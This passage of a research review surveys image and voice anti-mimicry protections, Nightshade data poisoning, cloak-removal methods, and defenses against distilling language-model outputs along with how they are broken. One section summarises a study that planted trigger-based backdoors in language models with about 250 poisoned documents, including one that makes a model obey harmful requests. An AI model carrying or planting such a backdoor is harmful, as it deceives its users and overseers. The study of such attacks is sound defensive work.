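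Hönig and colleagues tested protections on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists, assuming that every picture available to the imitator was protected. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures per artist and generated images from ten prompts, such as "a golden apple" and "a village in a thunderstorm". Five online workers compared each image with an imitation made from the artist's unprotected work. The table shows how often they preferred the imitation made from protected work, averaged over the ten artists. A rate of 50% means the protection had no visible effect.

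| Tool | No countermeasure: quality | No countermeasure: style | Noisy upscaling: quality | Noisy upscaling: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% | 21.8% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| Glaze 1.1.1 | 22.2% | 30.8% | 39.4% | 41.6% |
| Mist | 9.0% | 19.4% | 42.8% | 44.2% |

When quality and style were combined, the median artist's result after noisy upscaling was above 40% for every tool. The researchers also tried three other methods: adding noise alone, a diffusion purifier, and an improved version of IMPRESS, an earlier method for removing Glaze. When they chose the best of the four results for each prompt, the averages rose to between 51% and 62%. That comparison favours the imitator because it sets the best of four attempts against a single attempt from unprotected work.

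Glaze was already weak without any countermeasure. Hönig and colleagues reported that imitations from cloaked work won 30% of comparisons with imitations from ordinary work, about the same as the style score in the table. The original evaluation implied at most 10%, because 6% of imitations from cloaked work succeeded and 4% of those from ordinary work failed, and an imitation from cloaked work should win only if it succeeds or the other one fails.

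The likely reason is that Hönig and colleagues used a different fine-tuning script. The script that the Glaze developers sent them fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper named version 2.1, and it produced worse imitations even from unprotected art. Both versions use the same encoder, so a difference in encoders doesn't explain why the cloak failed.

The study's use of online workers may be a weakness, because careless answers push every score towards 50% and make a protection look broken. In a pilot, the answers were barely better than random, and the researchers added several quality checks before the main study. The low scores for Mist without countermeasures suggest the checks worked, since participants clearly noticed the damage there.

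Quality scores also varied widely between artists. For Glaze with noisy upscaling, they ranged from 12% to 56%. The generator copied the style of the artist at 12% poorly even from unprotected work, so Glaze may explain little of that low score.

### The Glaze team's reply

The Glaze developers had already answered one attempt to remove their cloaks. Cao and colleagues, who published IMPRESS in 2023, noticed that a cloaked picture changes more than an ordinary one when it passes through the encoder and decoder. IMPRESS therefore adds a second perturbation to make that change as small as possible:

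minimize over δ: ‖(x′ + δ) − D(E(x′ + δ))‖², with LPIPS(x′ + δ, x′) at most p

where x′ is the cloaked picture and D is the decoder. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, objected that Cao and colleagues had concentrated on painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whom the generator knew already. When they ran IMPRESS on cloaked work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations had obvious defects. IMPRESS also did badly on smooth painting styles and blurred pictures that had no cloak.

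They also objected to measuring success by whether CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, assigned an imitation to the right genre, because even a very poor cubist painting counts as cubist. The same objection applies to the original Glaze paper, which reported a 96% success rate on a similar measure alongside the artists' ratings. The developers say they stopped using that measure in October 2023.

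Hönig and colleagues' data partly support the claim about living artists. Across all three tools, noisy upscaling worked about equally well for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%). But for Glaze alone, the averages were 38% for contemporary artists and 43% for historical ones, a gap that could easily be chance with five artists in each group.

In a note on noisy upscaling, the Glaze team acknowledged that the method had a "significant impact" on version 1 of Glaze and some impact on version 2.0. They argued that it removes the cloak by replacing much of the picture with the upscaler's guesses, so "the attack is also throwing away the original art's pixels". They said it does the most damage to faces, textured art and high-contrast art, while smooth art with flat colours is easier to clean. They based this on their own version of the method. After Hönig and colleagues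 shared their code, the team added that the shared code produced better pictures.

The Glaze team released version 2.1 in June 2024, with what it called "short term tweaks" to resist noisy upscaling. The team reported stronger protection than in earlier versions and showed examples on a detailed photograph, a textured artwork and a smoother one, but gave no success rates. Hönig and colleagues had tested the previous version, 2.0, on one artist, Stas Voloshin, and obtained almost perfect imitations. He draws in a cartoon style, the kind of art the Glaze team considers most vulnerable, so the result may not hold for a textured oil painting. A newer version of Mist also failed to protect his work.

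The two groups also disagree about whether an imperfect tool is worth releasing. The Glaze team compares Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust a cloak will post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

The Glaze website describes the tool as "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry" and lists IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as known attacks. According to the site, Glaze also does little for styles that generators have already learned, such as impressionism or popular kinds of anime. Yet the same page states that compressing a picture or adding noise to it won't break the cloak. That may be true of each step alone, but adding noise and then upscaling did break version 1.1.

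### What an update does for published pictures

An updated cloak protects only the pictures that an artist processes again. The Glaze team expects artists to "re-glaze their images as needed", which helps against people who download the pictures later but can't change any copies already in training datasets, web archives or an imitator's own folder.

Shan and colleagues found that when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked with Glaze, raters still judged the protection successful 87.2% of the time. But the imitator in that test trained on cloaked and uncloaked pictures together. Someone who knows that Glaze came out in March 2023 can train on older pictures alone, and about 20 are enough to copy the style. The developers acknowledge that this leaves established artists exposed.

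Artists whose style is still changing have more to gain from cloaks. More than 81% of artists surveyed said their style had changed during their career, and half of these were less worried about theft of their old style. A new version of Glaze can protect their later style if it works and they use it from the start.

### Tests with newer tools

By 2026, imitators could remove cloaks with ordinary image generators instead of a specialised method. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, gave these generators protected pictures with short instructions such as "Denoise this image". They cleaned 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. CLIP then ranked Van Gogh among the three most likely styles for 74.6% of the imitations, compared with 1.3% without cleaning and 48.2% with INSIGHT,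 a specialised removal method.

Those percentages probably overstate how well the imitations worked, since the generator had already learned Van Gogh's style and CLIP measures style poorly. CLIP ranked Van Gogh first in only 4.1% of cases. In a separate test, six people compared pictures of cats from generators trained on protected photos. They preferred the pictures when the photos had been cleaned with GPT-4o, OpenAI's image generator, rather than with noisy upscaling or LightShed, a trained cloak remover. GPT-4o won at least 87% of comparisons on each measure of how well the pictures showed a cat. Pleimling and colleagues did not test Glaze.

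In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (November 2026), Kang, Park and colleagues reported more favourable evidence for cloaks. They applied six protections, not including Glaze, to 300 artworks and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one artwork at a time. After noisy upscaling, the best single protection still worked for 47 to 55% of the artworks, depending on the measure.

This test was easier for the protections to pass than the one in Hönig and colleagues' study. The protections changed pixel values by up to 18 levels, more than twice the usual 8, and the imitator had one picture instead of 18. An artwork counted as protected if it reached a score at which five raters had judged about half the generated images to be unusable or no longer in the artist's style, so many imitations of a protected artwork could still succeed.

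Kang and colleagues also addressed a problem raised in the 2024 study, that artists can't check how vulnerable they are. Some artworks are hard to protect with any method, and the difference between artworks is 1.6 to 1.9 times as large as the random variation between training runs. Their tool, PATINA, applies a short trial perturbation to an artwork and predicts how well each available protection would work. If none seems likely to survive noisy upscaling, it warns the artist. By one measure of style, only 33% of the artworks it warned about were protected at full strength, compared with 74% of the others. PATINA's predictions cover one known removal method, so an artwork that gets no warning may still be vulnerable to a later one.

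### Copying from a reference image

Many generators now accept a reference picture along with the prompt, so an imitator may not need to fine-tune anything. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) describes one such technique, Style Injection, which uses the generator's attention layers. These layers compare a "query" from each part of a picture with a set of "keys", then give that part the "values" attached to the relevant keys. Style Injection keeps the new picture's queries, which preserve its layout, and replaces its keys and values with the reference's, which carry the colours and brushwork.

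*Anti-Reference* (2024) argues that cloaks designed to disrupt fine-tuning are ineffective against generators that copy from a reference image without fine-tuning. This argument is most convincing for tools like Anti-DreamBooth, which is designed around the changes that fine-tuning makes to the denoiser. Glaze and Mist distort the encoder's output, so a generator that passes the reference through the same encoder could still receive the distorted version.

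The available tests give mixed and indirect evidence. In 2023, Shan and colleagues tested PEZ, a method that imitates a style from a single picture, on a Karla Ortiz painting cloaked with Glaze, and reported that Glaze withstood it. In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025), Tang, Ayambem and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.5 repaint artworks in unrelated styles, with and without protection. For both Glaze and Mist, the repainted protected artwork matched the requested style at least as well as the repainted unprotected one in about 54% of cases, which is close to the rate expected if the cloaks had no effect.

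The cloaks therefore did not stop people from editing the pictures. But the prompts asked for a style other than the artist's, so Tang and colleagues did not measure whether the cloaks hid the artist's own style. A cloak that fails to prevent such edits could still stop a generator from copying the artist's style in pictures of new subjects.

Researchers have since designed perturbations for generators that take reference images. Earlier ones for editors such as Flux Kontext try to reduce the generator's attention to the reference. *Copying As Defense* (2026) instead increases that attention so much in a few early layers that the editor returns a rough copy of the reference without making the requested change. The method is meant to prevent photo manipulation. It might also stop someone from generating a new picture in an artist's style, since the editor would return the old picture, but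 protection against edits doesn't establish that.

### Cloned voices

Voice cloning also usually works from a reference, a few seconds of recorded speech. The system uses the recording to compute a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, and then generates new sentences in that voice. Protective perturbations alter the recording slightly so that people still recognise the speaker but the system computes the wrong embedding.

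Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, tested three protections against voice cloning, AttackVC, AntiFake and VoiceGuard, on up to six cloning systems. They used five sentences from each of 25 speakers and measured how often two automated speaker verification systems accepted the clone as the real person. They kept only cases where at least one of the two accepted the clone made from the unprotected recording.

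They then tried to remove the perturbations with existing methods. The best was AudioPure, a diffusion purifier for sound, but it muffled the recordings and blurred some of the differences between speakers. Their own method, PhonePuRe, adds a second step to restore the lost detail. This step uses a transcript to identify the speech sound at each moment, since the protections disguise the speaker but leave the words intact. It is trained on pairs of ordinary recordings and their purified versions, so the imitator doesn't need to know which protection the speaker used.

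The table gives the share of clones that each verification system accepted.

| Protection | No countermeasure | After AudioPure | After PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVC | 10.8% and 10.8% | 73.4% and 77.7% | 75.0% and 86.1% |
| AntiFake | 15.2% and 16.4% | 40.1% and 45.1% | 66.0% and 76.2% |
| VoiceGuard | 3.6% and 3.9% | 65.6% and 71.2% | 72.3% and 83.0% |

Across all three protections, the first verification system accepted 59.7% of clones when the recordings were cleaned with AudioPure and 71.1% with PhonePuRe. The second accepted 81.8% with PhonePuRe. In a listening test with 20 people, the PhonePuRe clones also sounded more like the original speaker than those made with existing methods.

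The figures without countermeasures come mostly from tests in which the protector had full access to the imitator's cloning system. AntiFake was also tested on two systems the protector had no access to, OpenVoice and SeedVC. On those two, 33 to 46% of clones were accepted even though nobody had cleaned the recordings, compared with less than 6% on the other four systems. A speaker who posts a protected recording can't know which system an imitator will use, so the higher figures are more realistic.

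Fan and colleagues also computed new AttackVC perturbations with full knowledge of both the cloning system and PhonePuRe, but one of the verification systems still accepted more than 80% of the clones. They had to approximate how the purifier responds to small changes, because computing this exactly takes too much memory. A better approximation might produce stronger protection, but the protector would still have to guess which purifier the cloner would use before posting the recording.

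## Did poisoned images deter companies from scraping art?

Nightshade, a free tool released in January 2024 by the team behind Glaze, is designed to damage the image generators of companies that train on art without permission. There appears to be no public report that it damaged a commercial generator or led a company to start licensing art. By 2025, researchers had built a detector that recognised almost every picture altered with Nightshade.

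### Teaching a generator that cars are cows

Glaze is meant to stop an imitator from copying one artist's style. Nightshade targets the images a company's generator produces for ordinary words such as "car", so that the generator gets worse for everyone who uses it. Karla Ortiz, one of the artists whose work featured in the Glaze tests, had asked for something similar in 2022. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, she wanted a tool that would make a generator produce bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt.

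To poison a picture of a car, Nightshade changes it so that a surrogate feature extractor gives it nearly the same list of numbers as a picture of a cow:

minimize over δ: the distance between F(x + δ) and F(a), with a visible change of at most p

Here *F* is the extractor, *x* the picture of the car, *a* the picture of the cow, δ the perturbation and *p* the limit on its size. People still see a car, and the caption is still "car". A generator that trains on enough of these pairs starts to draw cows when asked for cars. Fowl and colleagues' adversarial poisons work in much the same way.

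The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* tells artists to choose one word for each picture's main subject and put it in the caption or near the picture online. For the strongest effect, every poisoned picture of a car should resemble the same wrong subject. If some resembled cows and others toasters, the generator would not learn to associate cars with any one wrong subject.

The Nightshade paper tested four image generators. The researchers trained one from scratch on about a million captioned pictures. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, its successor SDXL and DeepFloyd, were already trained, and they trained these further on 100,000 pictures plus the poison. Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt SDXL's output for a word. The damage also spread to related prompts. In an example from AIPressRoom's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back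 against generative AI*, poisoning "fantasy art" also changed the results for "a dragon" and for paintings by the fantasy illustrator Michael Whelan.

So few pictures can be enough because they compete only with ordinary pictures of the same subject, which make up a small part of the training data. But a company that trains a generator from scratch may use billions of pictures, including far more ordinary pictures of cars than these experiments used. Ben Zhao, who led the project, said in 2023 that real damage to larger models would take thousands of poisoned samples.

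### Does poison still work in larger training sets?

The best evidence on this comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that would make a model produce gibberish when its input contained a particular trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random word fragments.

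The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

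These results weaken the argument that a large enough dataset makes poison harmless, but they may not apply to Nightshade. A backdoor uses a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so clean documents don't teach the model a different response to it. Nightshade targets words like "car", and every ordinary picture of a car teaches the generator what the word means. The number of pictures needed to poison that word may therefore grow with the dataset, even if the number of documents needed for a backdoor doesn't.

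The experiment also doesn't show that altered data can prevent learning. The models learned normally from the clean text, and the attack succeeded because they learned from the poisoned documents too. If an artist planted a backdoor in a generator, the generator would malfunction when someone used her trigger, but it could still learn her style. The effect may not be permanent either. In a related test, a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behavior. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that companies normally do before releasing a model.

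### The argument for deterrence

Nightshade's makers told MediaNama (2024) that they wanted to make training on unlicensed data expensive enough for licensing to become "a viable alternative". They don't claim that it makes art impossible to learn from. Artists can already join opt-out lists or ask companies not to scrape their websites, but companies can ignore these requests, and it is hard to prove that they have. Poison doesn't rely on a company's goodwill, and even if a company can remove it, the effort may cost more than a licence.

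The Nightshade paper's first author, Shawn Shan, told The Markup (2023) that artists also benefit if companies filter out the poisoned pictures. The artists' work then stays out of the training data, which is what many of them wanted.

For each picture, a company that compares only costs has a reason to buy a licence when:

price of a licence < cost of checking the picture + expected damage from poison that gets through

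Suppose a company wants a billion pictures, and licences cost 10 cents each, or $100 million. If a person paid $15 an hour spent a minute checking each scraped picture, the checks would cost $250 million, and licences would be cheaper. If software could check each picture for a hundredth of a cent, the checks would cost $100,000. Poison that got past the software would have to do almost $100 million of damage before licences became the cheaper choice.

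The company can also limit the damage. It can test a new generator before release and, if it draws cows when asked for cars, go back to an earlier copy and leave out the suspect pictures. It can also train on pictures collected before Nightshade existed. The company loses recent art this way and may have to repeat an expensive training run.

The tool also burdens artists. The University of Chicago guide warns that on a computer without a suitable graphics card, a 20-minute job can take five hours if other large programs are running. Each artist who uses the tool has to spend this time, while any deterrence benefits all artists, including those who never use it.

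The guide also advises against telling the public that a picture is poisoned, because companies would then filter it out. This is hard to reconcile with Shan's argument that filtering is a win. An artist who mainly wants to keep her work out of training data should label it as poisoned, to give companies a selfish reason to skip it. Keeping the poison secret makes sense if the goal is to raise companies' costs, since the poisoned pictures then have to be hard to find.

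### Finding the poison automatically

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) showed in *LightShed* that the perturbations in poisoned pictures are not hard to find. Anyone can download Nightshade and run it on ordinary pictures to make as many pairs of original and poisoned pictures as they need. BridgePure relied on the same kind of access. LightShed uses the pairs to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and builds a new one from the compressed version. The autoencoder learns to output only the perturbation, which LightShed then subtracts from the poisoned picture.

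LightShed recognised 99.98% of the pictures poisoned with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on ordinary ones. If it did as well on the open web, artists would have to publish about 250,000 poisoned pictures of cars for 50 to get through. They might need fewer, because websites resize and compress pictures, which could make the perturbations harder to recognise. False alarms matter too, because a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of a billion pictures would throw away 10 million usable ones.

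Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed also removes Nightshade's perturbations effectively, so a company can clean the pictures that LightShed flags and train on them instead of discarding them. In that case the artist gets neither the exclusion that Shan described nor any damage to the generator. They also report that LightShed works against Glaze and several other tools, and that a single trained model can recognise perturbations from different tools.

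LightShed did worse in a later test on Mist, the style cloak. Pleimling and colleagues cleaned protected photos of cats with the version of LightShed that its developers had trained for Mist, then trained a generator on the cleaned photos. Fifteen online participants compared the resulting images with those from a generator trained on unprotected photos, and they preferred the second set more than 85% of the time.

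Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist. But participants showed no significant preference between cats from unprotected photos and cats from uncleaned Mist-protected photos. LightShed may therefore have damaged the photos itself, or the study may have been too small to detect Mist's effect. The study doesn't contradict the results for Nightshade, which Pleimling and colleagues did not test.

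Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of LightShed's developers, told the University of Cambridge that he sees the work as "a chance to co-evolve defenses" with the people who make protection tools. A new version of Nightshade could add a perturbation that the current detector misses, but a company could run that version on its own pictures and use the results to retrain the detector. Poisoned pictures already online would remain as easy to recognise as before.

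### Cleaning with ordinary image generators

A company may not even need a tool like LightShed. Pleimling and colleagues' work on Mist was part of a February 2026 study that used ordinary image generators to remove six kinds of protection from pictures, without adapting the method to any of them.

Most of these generators clean a picture much as diffusion purifiers do, but they also compress it first, which discards some faint detail.

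One of the six protections, SIREN, acts through training, as Nightshade does. It adds a coating that a generator learns during fine-tuning, so that an artist can later trace the generator's pictures back to her work. Without cleaning, the test traced every generated picture to the coated training data. After the researchers cleaned the training pictures with FLUX, an openly available generator, the test traced only 1.6%. Another protection, UnGANable, is meant to prevent deepfakes made from a photo of a face. Before cleaning, it kept a face-editing model from reproducing any of the faces in the test. After the researchers cleaned the photos with Stable Diffusion 3, the model reproduced 77.8% of them.

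Newer image generators were usually better than older ones at removing the protection from pictures. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 both did better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 against SIREN and UnGANable. A company that keeps protected pictures can therefore expect to have better tools for cleaning them later.

Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make the protections survive cleaning. They recomputed UnGANable's perturbations while repeatedly running each picture through the cleaning model. In a test of 17 pictures, only 17% stayed protected. SIREN's coating did not survive at all with the same approach.

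Broad, coarse patterns may be harder to remove than fine ones. VINE, a watermark that uses such patterns, was still detectable in 87.8% of pictures after cleaning with FLUX. But most of its signal lay near the edges, and trimming away 0.7% of each picture reduced detection to 6.6%. A poison that spread coarse patterns across the whole picture might be harder to remove, though the changes could be easier to see.

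The cost of cleaning pictures affects whether poisoning deters scraping. Pleimling and colleagues used GPT-4o, the best generator they tried, on only some of the pictures because of its price. Running a large generator on a billion pictures would cost much more than running a detector on them, so a company would probably look for poisoned pictures first, then clean or discard only those. The cost of getting round Nightshade would then depend mostly on how many pictures artists had poisoned, and a company could avoid the cost of cleaning those pictures by discarding them.

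### What companies did

A deterrent can work even on companies that could defeat it, if they believe the art isn't worth the trouble. Companies have little reason to announce that poison damaged one of their models, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that Nightshade never did any harm.

Artists' demand for such tools is easier to show than deterrence. The LightShed project page reports more than 8.8 million downloads of Glaze and Nightshade combined. That figure doesn't show how many poisoned pictures artists posted, or how many ended up in a company's training data. An article from the Actuaries Institute, an Australian professional body, calls the effect "still untested in the real world". It adds that ruining a whole generator would take an enormous number of poisoned pictures, and that widespread effects might take years of retraining to appear.

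MIT Technology Review contacted the companies behind the image generators DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for an article about these tools. Only OpenAI, which makes DALL-E, replied. Its spokesperson said it was always working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". 80 Level, a website for digital artists, took the word "abuse" as a sign that the tools work. OpenAI seems to have taken the threat seriously, but its stated response was to resist poison, which would make licences less attractive by the reasoning above.

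In 2025, OpenAI announced that it would block some requests for pictures in the style of living artists. The announcement followed a public argument about copyright, after ChatGPT users made many pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The change restricted what users could ask for, but didn't commit OpenAI to leaving artists' work out of its training data.

Lawsuits make it even harder to credit Nightshade with any change in licensing. By June 2025, the photo agency Getty Images was in court against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, over the use of Getty's pictures for training. Disney and Universal had just sued Midjourney over its image generator. For a company that began paying for art around that time, the risk of being sued would have been a more obvious reason than the risk of poisoned pictures.

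## Can a model's answers be made useless for training a rival?

Anyone who buys access to a language model can save its answers and train a rival model on them. Several methods alter the answers so that the rival learns less. The best-known ones reduce the accuracy of a rival that trains on the answers as given, but rivals that adapt to the alterations have recovered most of the lost accuracy. The methods that held up better mostly did so by removing reasoning that customers may want to read.

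The trace is the reasoning that the company's model (the teacher) writes before its final answer. It is usually the most useful part of the output for training the rival's model (the student), because it shows how to break a problem into steps.

Developers have commercial and safety reasons to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. A rival can gain expensive capabilities for a small fraction of their development cost, and the student model may not learn the teacher's refusals of dangerous requests. In September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI issued an advisory about industrial-scale distillation campaigns by AI companies based in China against American ones. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) cites the advisory as evidence that distillation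 campaigns have also targeted smaller commercial models.

### Antidistillation sampling

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one according to those probabilities. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the probabilities so that the teacher more often picks tokens that are bad for a student to learn from.

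The company doesn't know which student the learner will train, so it uses a small proxy student, which serves the same purpose as the surrogate in the image methods. In principle, it could test each possible next token by training the proxy on it for one step and checking whether the proxy got better or worse at maths. But that would take a training step and a complete maths test for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in every answer.

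Savani and colleagues found a much cheaper calculation:

1. Before answering any customers, compute the direction in which changing the proxy's weights would raise its loss on maths problems fastest.
2. Save a second copy of the proxy with its weights shifted by a tiny amount, ε, in that direction. This copy is slightly worse at maths.
3. At each position in an answer, run both copies and compare the probabilities they give to every token.
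4. Use the difference to adjust the teacher's own score for each token, then draw the next token.

The adjusted score of a token *x* is:

score(x) = log p_T(x) / τ + λ × [ log p_W(x) − log p_P(x) ] / ε

Here p_T, p_P and p_W are the probabilities from the teacher, the proxy and the worsened copy. The temperature τ controls how random the teacher's choices are, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The teacher draws each token with probability proportional to exp(score).

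The comparison works because training on a token makes that token more likely. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, training on that token moves the proxy's weights partly in the direction that makes it worse at maths. For very small steps, the comparison ranks tokens exactly as the slow test would.

Suppose a teacher is halfway through a maths problem and would continue with "so" 60% of the time, "then" 39% and the irrelevant word "fiber" 1%. At a temperature of 1, adjustments of −1 for "so", +1 for "then" and +4 for "fiber" change those probabilities to 12%, 58% and 30%. If the company halves λ, which halves the adjustments, they become 34%, 59% and 7%. A higher λ harms the student more but also makes the answers worse for customers.

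Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. They tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and MATH, a harder set. A student trained on the teacher's altered traces did worse than before distillation, while the teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly. Making the teacher's choices more random instead had the same effect only when its accuracy fell to 20%. The effect transferred between model families, since the proxy and the student came from different ones.

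An accuracy of 70% is a large loss for customers, since the same teacher reached about 87% on GSM8K without protection in later tests. Savani and colleagues presented the method as a proof of concept.

### DOGe and the product of experts

Antidistillation sampling needs the proxy for every token the teacher generates. In 2025, Pingzhi Li and colleagues introduced Defensive Output Generation (DOGe), which needs a proxy student only during retraining. DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into token probabilities, to push these probabilities away from the proxy student's.

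The company can't adjust DOGe's strength without retraining the model, as Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) add that retraining on a few benchmarks can make a model forget other skills. They also found that DOGe's traces change topic abruptly or repeat themselves in different words.

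Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, proposed a simpler rule that needs a proxy but no gradients. They assume that a student has most to learn where the teacher is much more confident than the proxy, and measure the value of a token as log p_T(x) − log p_S(x), where p_S is the proxy's probability. Making valuable tokens less likely gives a weighted product of the two models' probabilities, known as a product of experts:

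p(x) is proportional to p_T(x)^(1−γ) × p_S(x)^γ

The strength γ ranges from 0, which leaves the teacher unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the proxy. Suppose the teacher takes a clever step 60% of the time and a routine one 40%, while the proxy takes them 10% and 90% of the time. With γ at 0.65, the released answers contain the clever step only 22% of the time. Nonsense stays rare because both models assign it a low probability.

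This rule also slows generation less. On GSM8K, generating answers took 1.64 times as long as without protection, compared with 2.93 times for antidistillation sampling. An AI judge also rated its traces higher on whether a reader could check each step.

### Students that give useful answers more weight

A learner who has collected altered answers doesn't have to treat them all alike. Allouah and colleagues trained a student that estimates how useful each answer is and gives the useful ones more weight:

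v = −⟨ gradient of the loss on held-out problems, gradient of log p(answer) ⟩

weight = exp(ηv) / [ sum of exp(ηv) over all answers in the batch ]

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The value *v* is high when training on an answer would lower the student's loss on problems the learner has kept aside. The sharpness η controls how strongly the student favours such answers. When η is zero, the student is a passive learner.

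Antidistillation sampling uses the same product of gradients, with the opposite sign. But the company has to compute it for a proxy model, whereas the learner has the actual student and can update the estimate during training.

The table shows the results for the same teacher and student models that Savani and colleagues used. Accuracies are rounded to whole per cents.

| Benchmark | Protection | Teacher | Passive student | Reweighting student |
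|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the reweighting student's by only about 5, roughly as much as the teacher's score fell. Reweighting made almost no difference when the answers were unaltered, so the reweighting student's gain came from overcoming the protection, not from its extra held-out problems.

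Part of the explanation is that the protection damages some traces far more than others. One trace began with a sensible step about a spaceship's speed and then repeated the word "raiding" line after line. The reweighting student gave such traces little weight. Discarding obviously broken traces helped much less. When Allouah and colleagues removed every trace with an unexpected script or a token repeated more than eight times in a row, the passive student gained only 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling and 5.5 against the product of experts. The reweighting student, trained on all the traces, was still about 13 to 16 points ahead.

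The right strength setting, λ, also depends on the proxy. When the researchers replaced the 3-billion-weight proxy with one half that size and kept the same λ, the teacher's accuracy under antidistillation sampling fell to 21%. After they lowered λ, the teacher's accuracy recovered to 82%, and the reweighting student again reached 52%. A company would have to retune the protection whenever it changed the proxy.

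Allouah and colleagues consider their results a lower limit on what an adaptive learner can recover, because their student only reweighted answers it already had, without querying the teacher again.

### Asking the teacher again

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a protection works without specifying what the learner can do. They describe a learner by how many different questions it has, how many times it can query the teacher, and which features the company's interface offers. Earlier tests mostly assumed that a learner asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back.

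Libon and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test of antidistillation sampling with 5,231 questions, at settings that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or more. They deleted repetitive passages from the traces before training. This required no extra queries or knowledge of the protection, yet it raised the student's accuracy well above the published figures. At every setting they tried, the student did better than it had before distillation, so the traces were still useful for training.

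The results of Allouah and colleagues' filter look much weaker, but the filter discarded whole traces, while Libon and colleagues removed only the repetitions and kept the surrounding reasoning.

Next, they let the learner repeat a question up to twice if the first answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as questions, the student almost fully recovered at the three weakest of the five settings. Stronger settings required more queries, but an ordinary customer would also have to ask more often at those settings to get a correct answer, so the company can't easily forbid retries. With only as many queries as such a customer would need, the student came close to full recovery at the stronger settings too.

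The last change used an interface feature that lets customers supply the opening words of the model's reply. Supplying a single ordinary word raised the student's accuracy by about 5 points, and with enough queries the student almost fully recovered at all five settings. A company that offers this feature could therefore weaken its own protection. DeepSeek offers it, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

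Retries depend on the learner knowing which answers are wrong. GSM8K comes with correct answers, but a learner who collects legal advice or short stories has nothing similar to check them against.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

All these tests measured the student right after distillation. A company building a competitive model would probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either method alone, in experiments with models of up to 3 billion weights.

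One test of antidistillation sampling used a Qwen student with 0.5 billion weights and a teacher with 1.5 billion. The three strengths tested reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. Right after distillation, the protection had lowered the student's accuracy. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on traces from the first two settings were almost as good as one trained on unaltered traces. The gap remained at the strongest setting, but there the teacher gave its customers mostly wrong answers.

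The two recovered students also did better than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, so reinforcement learning doesn't fully explain their recovery. Distillation on the altered traces had given them something useful that the accuracy test afterward did not detect.

Accuracy on a single attempt can miss much of what a student model is able to do. A student that solves a problem once in 50 attempts on average will almost always fail it on a single attempt, but it has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning can then build on that success. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation is particularly good at raising the share of problems a model can solve given many attempts.

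The researchers warn that reinforcement learning results from some Qwen models don't hold for other model families, yet both models in this experiment were Qwen models. A Llama student might recover less. On the other hand, a learner who planned to use reinforcement learning anyway would need no extra work to overcome the protection.

### An add-on trained in advance

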